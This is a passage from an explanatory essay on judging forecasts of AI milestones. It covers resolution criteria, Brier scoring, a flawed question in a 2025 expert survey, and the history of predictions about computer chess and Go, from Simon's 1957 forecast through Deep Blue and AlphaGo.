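# How to judge forecasts of early AI milestones in games and professional work

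## What a milestone forecast says and how it is tested

A forecast of an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone predicts when a machine will reach a stated achievement, such as beating the best human at a board game, passing an examination or doing a job that someone now does for pay. Researchers, company heads and economists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and many also drew conclusions about the effects on workers. Some forecasts gave dates that were decades too early, and others gave dates that were years too late. Judging a forecast requires knowing exactly what the forecaster predicted and what would count as a miss.

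*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented several hundred experts with a scenario in which, by the end of 2030, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI. The study was done for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Two careful readers could still disagree in 2031 about whether this prediction had come true. "No human" suggests a comparison with the best freelancer alive, but the prediction doesn't specify whether she can use AI tools, whether the AI can ask the client questions, or how many attempts it gets. Some readers would be satisfied if the AI wrote a single brilliant program, while others would want the same quality week after week. The AI could also outperform every engineer but charge a hundred times as much, in which case it wouldn't threaten their income.

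Forecasters close such gaps with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. In their 2030 scenarios, Murphy and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if a system has it "inexpensively" and "reliably". The computing may cost no more than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional working on the task for the same time, and the system must usually be at least as dependable as the people who did the task for a living in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later used different thresholds when it asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with broad human-level ability. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the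 cost of human labour. A system three times as expensive as a person would therefore meet the cost rule for AGI but not the one for the 2030 scenarios.

### Feasible, demonstrated, adopted, felt in employment

Even when a forecast has tight criteria, readers often mistake the event it predicts for a different one. A task becomes feasible when someone could build a system to do it. Researchers who answered a large 2016 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in under a year if it chose to. Demonstration comes when a team has built the system and shown it working. Adoption means that firms use it in ordinary work. Employment changes when the system affects the number of people in the occupation, their hours or their pay.

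These events can happen far apart in time. A lab could have the means to automate freelance programming but spend its money on other projects. A company could finish such a system and not release it, or clients could refuse to give it their code. Clients who adopted it might order more software because it costs less, which would keep their engineers busy. Murphy and colleagues told their panelists to consider capabilities rather than adoption, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep a capable system out of use.

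Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different things. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Such lags are a weak guide to future ones because software can spread much faster. The chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

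Economists tie AI capability only loosely to employment in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 would at least be able to complete coding tasks that take a person five days and help run research laboratories. Yet they expected economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force to stay close to past trends, citing slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. They forecast a large fall in labour force participation, from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, only when the institute asked them to assume the fastest scenario, and they attributed about half of that fall to AI. In the working paper of the same title, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced the experts' disagreement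 mainly to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less to how soon it would arrive, so a correct milestone date would leave the more disputed part of the question about jobs open.

### How people form forecasts

In expert surveys, people who know the field give a date, a probability or a range. The institute's panel, LEAP, had 339 experts in its first three rounds, and on many questions each gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts put their middle estimate at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more, a spread that the median alone doesn't show.

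Survey results also depend on who responds and how the question is worded. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good, compared with 14% of the people they had invited, but correcting for this made no meaningful difference to the results. Wording has mattered more. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2016 survey had already shown a similar effect.

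Tournaments and prediction markets add a reward for being right. In a tournament, participants give probabilities on many questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The institute identifies its "superforecasters" this way. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical tournament funded by American intelligence. In a market, traders buy contracts that pay out if the event occurs, and the price serves as a probability. Such crowds react to news faster than an annual survey, and the forecasting platform Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this record carries over to distant and unprecedented events. Few traders want to tie up money for decades, and prices in a thinly traded market are easy to manipulate. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists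 still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measure will keep changing at its past rate. The measure might be a chess program's rating, a score on a standard test, or the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can finish. The method's great merit is that anyone can repeat the calculation. The forecaster must still choose which measure to use, what year to start the trend from, and what level corresponds to the milestone.

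Individual judgement is the oldest method and the hardest to check. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. His forecast gives a clear date but no test for the achievement, and "increasingly likely" could mean 20% or 80%. Company heads may know of unreleased results that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

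### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecaster has stated a number and the outcome is known, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong every time. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a machine winning a game, 70% to its passing a professional examination and 20% to its finishing half of a set of freelance jobs, all within two years. The machine wins the game but fails the examination and finishes fewer than half of the jobs. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.18. The examination forecast adds the most to the score because squaring gives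 confident mistakes much more weight.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts, grouped by the probability given. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose ten of twenty events occur. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster gives 90% to ten of the events, of which nine occur, and 10% to the other ten, of which one occurs. She is equally well calibrated and has a better Brier score of 0.09.

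Is 0.18 good, then? Nobody can say until they know how hard the questions were. If ten difficult milestones all fall due within a year and none arrives, a person who answered "no" to everything earns a perfect 0 without knowing anything about AI. A fair test sets the forecaster beside simple rules that anyone could have followed on the same questions. "No change" assumes that things stay as they are, so a milestone not yet reached gets a probability of 0. Trend extrapolation turns the past rate of progress into a probability. The constant rule gives every question the same figure, here 50%. With invented numbers throughout, the example comes out like this:

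| Milestone | Outcome | Forecaster | No change | Trend extrapolation | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the game | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Passes the examination | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Finishes half the freelance jobs | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **0.33** | **0.07** | **0.25** |

The forecaster beat the "no change" and constant forecasts, but extending past progress in a straight line would have been more accurate. The person running the comparison has to fix each rule before the outcomes are known, because a trend line or constant chosen afterwards can beat almost any forecaster.

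Forecasts of quantities can be compared in the same way, using the distance from the true figure instead of the Brier score. LEAP's median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, while continuing the past trend would give 6.8% growth. If growth turns out to be near 6%, the median expert's forecast will have been less accurate than the trend.

### Bounded and open-ended tasks

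A bounded task has fixed rules or inputs and a clear test of success; a game or an automatically graded problem is the standard case. In an open-ended task someone must partly work out the goal, the inputs or the standard of success, and a person must judge the result. Many tasks fall between the two, and they can differ in several respects at once:

- **Clear goal.** Checkmate ends a chess game. A client who asks for "a modern-looking website" may discover what she wants only on seeing the first draft.
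- **Complete information.** Both chess players see the whole board. A freelancer may have to ask for a missing password, or guess why the last engineer left the code as it is.
- **Quick feedback.** A game ends within hours. A weakness in a program may stay hidden for a year.
- **Automatic scoring.** A computer can mark a programming puzzle by running it on test cases, while a report or a design needs a reader with taste and some knowledge of the client.
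- **Cost of error.** A machine can lose a million practice games at no cost to anyone. One wrong payment to a supplier costs real money, so the employer wants checks, and the checks take up paid time.

Forecasts are far easier to test when they concern bounded tasks. In late 2025, LEAP's panelists predicted the best score an AI model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert forecast for 2026 was 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents these forecasts and reports that models had already outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. There is no comparable benchmark for whether AI outperforms every freelance engineer.

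According to Sarma and colleagues, AI models often reach top scores on leading benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) within two years of the benchmarks' release, and researchers have documented test questions leaking into the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues add that controlled tests can show that a model has narrow skills, but the broad abilities that matter most may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

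### When a panel's opinion settles the question

Some forecasts concern things that no instrument measures, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". One solution is to have a panel of experts decide later, which gives forecasters a definite outcome to predict. They are then predicting the panel's judgment rather than the progress itself, and the first LEAP report shows how easily even specialists lose track of the difference.

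Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The line about freelance engineers comes from the rapid scenario. They then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. A survey of the panel in December 2030 will determine the answer. If the membership has changed much by then, the institute will recruit a group with the original mix, which included 40% computer scientists and 35% policy specialists. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

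A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. titotal points out that the probability of rapid progress, the probability that most panelists will report it, and the share of panelists who will report it are separate quantities. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it is not. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the 23% she gives rapid progress itself.

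When a question asks what share of panelists will give a certain answer, a forecaster's best reply can depend on the scoring rule, even if her view of AI stays the same. Suppose 90% of panelists would answer "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other. If the organisers score replies by squared error, her best reply is the average of the two shares weighted by her probabilities, again 36%. If they score by absolute error, her best reply is 20%, the share in the world she considers more likely.

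After an exchange with titotal, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The researchers defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a bare opinion about "rapid progress" and that a panel's collective verdict deserves more trust than one member's. They also objected that the flaw affected one question of 18 and did not undermine the report's five main findings. titotal accepted much of this but held that the damage to the one question was permanent, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Bouchard separately noted that calling one of three scenarios the "best match" is a weaker claim than saying it will come true, and that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose.

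titotal proposed asking experts directly for their probability of each scenario, and adding a question about the panel that organisers can score. In its 2026 question on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute did at least ask for a probability, in this case that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute reports that the median expert answered 80%, with 2050 as the median date if it happens. These are still forecasts of a vote, and a panel could take years to agree that AGI exists after a system has met the definition.

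## Chess: a ten-year forecast that took forty, and what it was taken to mean for work

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs, and it appeared in a journal early the next year. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

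- A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

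The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints much of Simon's reasoning. Simon told his audience that their mathematics worked on well-structured problems, which someone can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most executive decisions are different. A manager drafts a sick-leave policy in words rather than numbers, and nobody has a formula for a good school system. Simon argued that computers could now begin to tackle such problems too, with heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to narrow a search to the promising options.

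His main example was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had built to look for proofs in logic. It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from A, a computer that designed small electric motors to order, one that played fair checkers, and the ILLIAC computer in Illinois, which composed music. Several machines could play chess at a basic level. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", then based his ten-year forecasts on these developments and the speed of research.

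Simon extrapolated a trend he had not measured. He gave no figure for how strong chess programs were, how fast they were improving or how far they were from the champion's level. The gap was very large. Many years later, he conceded that a bright ten-year-old had beaten the chess program he and Newell wrote in the 1950s.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant the words exactly as people mean them when talking about humans. Bellman's *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* also advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet in his own time never to make negative predictions.

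### Levy's bet and Deep Blue

*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a cocktail party in Edinburgh in August 1968, just after Simon's ten-year forecast had expired. David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a professor of AI at Stanford, who remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. McCarthy took half of the bet, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half.

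This forecast was much better made than Simon's because it had a named opponent, a deadline and a penalty for being wrong. It also set the machine an easier task, since Levy was an International Master, a title below grandmaster, and nowhere near the world championship. In Toronto in 1978, Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ to 1½, with one draw and one loss, according to The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. He had studied the mistakes such programs made. Against an earlier version, he had deliberately played an inferior opening move to take the program out of its stored openings. He expected it to exchange knights, as it tended to do, and this gave him the position he wanted.

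In 1973, five years into the bet, Levy went further. He wrote that no program would gain the International Master title before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". Chess officials would decide whether a program could hold the title, but his claim about strength was wrong. In December 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, so the score somewhat overstates the program's strength. But Deep Thought and another program, Hitech, also defeated two respected grandmasters that year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

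IBM then backed the development of Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had beaten Deep Thought easily in 1989. In February 1996, he lost the first game of a match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) notes that this was the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov went on to win that match, but he lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

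Simon's ten-year forecast took thirty-nine and a half years to come true. Levy had called the idea science fiction, and it happened twenty-four years later. Simon's error was larger in years, but Levy's long-range remark was a different kind of error, because anyone who believed it would have stopped watching for it to happen.

A sceptic about computer chess could have been right for decades by repeating one forecast. If she had announced every November from 1957 onwards that no computer would beat the world champion in the next ten years, her first thirty forecasts would have been right and the following ten wrong. She could not have known from her record of successes when to stop. As late as 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether a computer would *ever* beat the best human.

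Levy changed his mind early. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, a blog post, sets the 1973 remark beside a 1979 interview in which he was certain that a computer would one day be a "terrifyingly good" world champion. He traced the change to a 1974 tournament in Stockholm. While commenting on a game there, he told the audience that he would be very surprised if a program gave up a piece for a merely positional advantage, and within minutes the program did so.

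Levy's other reason was that he expected computers to become perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade. He was right about the result, but chess machines gained less speed than that in nearly twice the time. Chess 4.7 examined about 3,000 positions a second in 1978, and published figures for Deep Blue in 1997 range from 100 million to 200 million, an increase of between 33,000 and 67,000 times.

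One can even dispute that the event Simon forecast took place in 1997. *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Crocker, 1997), a post to an internet mailing list, pointed out that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship. That objection doesn't apply to later chess programs. But a federation awards the title of world chess champion, and the match in New York was not for that title. Simon's exception for rules that bar computers makes the forecast even harder to judge, because he didn't say whether such a ban would void the forecast or let a machine qualify by strength alone.

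### Simon's defence

In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Stewart (1994) asked Simon about the rosy predictions of AI researchers. Simon conceded very little, replying that three of his four predictions had come true within the ten years and that he was off "by a factor of four" on chess, which would take 40 years instead of 10. This was a new forecast, since Deep Blue's victory was still three years away. It turned out correct to the year, though Simon had already seen machines beat grandmasters when he made it.

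He marked the other three predictions generously. For the music, he had played recordings of two computer compositions to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. But he had predicted acceptance by critics and *considerable* aesthetic value. He had also told his audience in 1957 that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so by the test he used in 1994, the prediction had more or less come true before he made it.

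Simon admitted that one could quibble about the word "most" in his psychology forecast, but the objection is more serious than that. Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter of the idea, and found that as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. They date the idea's wide acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon also remembered promising a "significant" mathematical theorem, but in 1957 he had promised an important new one, which computers produced only decades later.

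Simon's score depends on how strictly his four predictions are marked. He stated no probabilities, but if he had given each prediction 90%, three successes out of four would give him a Brier score of (3 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 4, or 0.21. That is slightly better than the 0.25 he would have received by saying 50% to everything. If a strict marker allowed none of the four, his score would be 0.81.

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wrote to ask Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He did not explain what made them successful. If he meant that the events happened eventually, then the ten-year limit was irrelevant,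 and no prediction of something possible could ever fail. A better defence is that he was right about what machines could do when many informed people, including Levy in 1973, thought otherwise. Even in May 1997 the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to win easily. On that reading, Simon deserves credit for claiming that a computer could become the best player, but not for the date he gave.

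In the *Omni* interview, Simon said his "alibi" for the delay was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. There is some support for this. Levy recalled meeting people in 1972 who were writing a chess program in secret because their university would have accused them of wasting computer time. But no number of extra programmers in the 1960s could have supplied a machine that examined 100 million positions a second.

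In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, a pair of articles written after the match, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that speed alone didn't explain Deep Blue's victory. Its speed had only doubled since 1996, which let it look less than one move further ahead. But grandmasters saw a qualitative change in its play, and Simon and Munakata attributed most of this to better chess knowledge, such as valuing a bishop differently depending on the arrangement of the pawns. Their argument is persuasive about Deep Blue's last step from narrow defeat to narrow victory. However, human experts almost never consider more than 1,000 branches before a move, and Deep Blue examined billions of positions. Simon had expected programs to succeed by searching selectively, as people do, and Deep Blue's win depended far more on computing power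 than he had reckoned in 1957.

### Was such optimism typical?

Simon's predictions are quoted so often that they have come to represent a whole generation of researchers. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original sources on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and found that some early researchers, though not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The great majority of early publications gave no dates, and sceptics may have had less reason to write their views down.

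Some of the famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found errors elsewhere in the article, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing. The earliest survey he could find is from 1972, and it asked 67 British and American computer scientists when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. These replies were fairly cautious, but the survey came after several disappointments and doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1957.

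Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were quite common. Many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen old predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

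That conclusion rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data had no column showing whether a person was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how the person reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. People such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and observed that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

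Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, and people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic. Only the wide disagreement and a milder version of the cluster remain from the 2012 paper's findings.

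The database contains little evidence about Simon's contemporaries. Muehlhauser counted only five forecasts in it by the earliest AI scientists. Most of the rest came from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s and from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and the people who assembled the collection had ties to the same circles. The resemblance between failed and recent predictions is also weak evidence, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failed, which excludes everyone who named a distant year. These data are too weak to justify discounting a new forecast because "AI researchers always say twenty years."

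### From the chessboard to the workforce

Chess mattered to the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s because they believed that whoever grasped the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, according to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. Simon himself extended the conclusion to employment, writing that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this sentence from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would put the deadline at 1985, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay.

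Simon's forecast failed badly as a statement of what was feasible, but in context it did not predict mass unemployment. He immediately added that people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work at which they were *relatively* least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can process 60 invoices or settle 6 complaints in an hour, while a clerk can process 6 invoices or settle 3 complaints. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to settle one complaint it could process 10 invoices, while the clerk could process only 2 in the time they take to settle one. A firm with few machines therefore does best to put them on invoices and leave the complaints to the clerk.

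Simon expected people to keep some manual work, operating machinery on rough ground, certain kinds of unstructured problem-solving, and face-to-face services. They would do rather less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that these predictions hold up remarkably well. He argues that machines take on tasks with a well-defined structure, while people crowd into work that needs judgement in ambiguous situations, or simply eyes and legs. He thinks the cause is economic and would persist even if AI had no fixed limits, because specialised machines will still be worth building.

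The list was good, but its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. In 1985 people still drove earth-movers and settled complaints because no machine could do so adequately. Comparative advantage becomes interesting only when people keep work that machines can also do, and that was never tested. Even then, people might not earn a decent wage. If the firm in the example could rent as many machines as it liked at a dollar an hour, and each settled six complaints an hour, it would have no reason to pay more than 50 cents an hour to a clerk who settles three.

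### Human-computer teams

After 1997 chess provided a more cheerful model of work. Seirawan mentioned that Kasparov had suggested a contest in which each player would have a laptop. Kasparov called it Advanced Chess and played the first match in León, Spain, in 1998, against Veselin Topalov. It ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers apparently cancelled much of his advantage, since neither player now missed tactics.

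A "freestyle" chess tournament held online in 2005 admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a computer badly. The economist Tyler Cowen built much of his 2013 book *Average Is Over* on such teams. He expected good incomes for perhaps 10 to 15% of workers, those who could add something to an intelligent machine, and used the freestyle players as an example of how they would do it.

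Chess supports that forecast only if the human partner makes the team stronger than the same program running alone, and continues to do so as programs improve. The 2005 result is decent evidence that the partner helped at the time, but it comes from one tournament in which teams differed in hardware, preparation and skill. Cowen himself raised a doubt in late 2013, the year of the book, when he wrote on his blog that a turning point in freestyle chess might be near.

 

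Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, offers a longer record. In recent world championship finals, almost every game has ended in a draw. Two programs playing alone would probably draw most of those games too, so the human partners seldom change the result. Few events entered the same program both with and without a human partner, so it is hard to say in which year the partner stopped making a difference. On a generous estimate, human-computer teams were the strongest players in chess for about fifteen to twenty years, which is less than half of a working life.

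Professional chess did much better than the teams. Seirawan had predicted in 1997 that players would train with computers and go on playing one another, just as people still admire a horse that would lose a race to a train. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for the world title and a prize fund of $2.5 million, although a program on an ordinary phone could have beaten either of them.

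Chess champions kept their profession because spectators and sponsors pay for a contest between people. Stronger moves from a machine don't replace that contest, and organisers treat computer help during a game as cheating. Athletes and concert musicians are in a similar position, and so to a lesser degree are teachers and carers whose clients value the person as well as the service. But a company that hires a bookkeeper or a programmer mostly wants correct accounts or working software, and it has no reason to forbid the machine. Even in chess, the protection covers only the small number of players who can draw a crowd or attract pupils. Simon's 1957 forecast made an exception for rules that might bar the computer from competition. That exception made the forecast harder to score, but it described fairly accurately how the champions would keep their jobs.

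## Go: expert opinion against a simple trend

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, people who doubted that computers could match human thought pointed to the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Go is a bounded task like chess, but Deep Blue's method did not transfer easily to it. A Go player has roughly 200 possible moves at each turn, against a few dozen in chess. Go positions are also harder to judge. A chess program can make a rough estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, but a Go stone's value depends on whether the stones around it will survive, which may not become clear until much later in the game.

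AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the result the following January. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. Someone judging a forecast about "the best human" could use either of the last two dates. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017, partly because a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. Most forecasters had a win over a top professional in mind, so March 2016 is the fairer date for judging them.

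### Forecasts from a century to four years

The longest estimate came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player in Princeton. He told a *New York Times* journalist in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. This showed how weak the programs were at the time but didn't measure how fast they were improving. In a 2016 article by the same journalist, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut said he had been "way off".

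David Levy, who won his chess bet in 1978, had been telling people since the mid-1990s that Go would take until about 2035. Go experts can rarely explain why one position is better than another, so Levy assumed that programmers would struggle to put the experts' knowledge into a machine. He admitted his mistake in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before the match with Lee.

A show of hands in June 2012 suggests that computer scientists were too pessimistic about Go, but it is limited evidence. It took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which 33 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, were due to attend. Someone asked when a computer would beat the best Go players, and the moderator counted down in steps of ten years. Only one person chose less than ten years, and the audience laughed. But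 many people never raised a hand, and there is no record of how each laureate voted. A fair number chose "10 years", which some may have taken to mean "within ten years". Ken Thompson, a computer chess pioneer, had also just told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had once been about chess.

In 2014 a reporter for *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought that might be too optimistic, according to the extract in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). The philosopher Nick Bostrom also gave about a decade in *Superintelligence*, published the same year, if programs kept improving by one rank a year.

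Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, came closer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that engineers could build a champion-level machine within ten years. He proposed using brute force on a computer up to a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by playing out random games from it, would matter much. AlphaGo reached that level within the ten years, but his reasoning was mostly wrong, since AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search that examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

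In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. This account is second-hand, from Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match with Lee. In 2015, Brundage also asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved one form of poker, about Go. Bowling said it would take five years at most.

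| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | at least 81 years too late |
| Levy | after 1994 | about 2035 | about 19 years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | none |
| Yamashita | 2011 | about 2015 | about 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
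| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | none |

These seven people are not a representative sample of expert opinion. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on Go, and he suspected that people who said the win came a decade early were relying on a few well-known pessimists.

The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) produced a probability, but for an easier event, beating any professional rather than the best one. The community forecast was 90% and the answer was yes, which gives a Brier score of 0.01. However, the question opened on 22 December 2015 and stayed open until 1 March 2016, five weeks after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, so the 90% may reflect the news more than foresight.

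### The stones-per-year calculation

Go's ranking system provides a convenient scale for extrapolation. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game. Professionals have their own nine dan ranks, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats each professional rank as a third of a stone, which makes the top one equivalent to amateur 9 dan.

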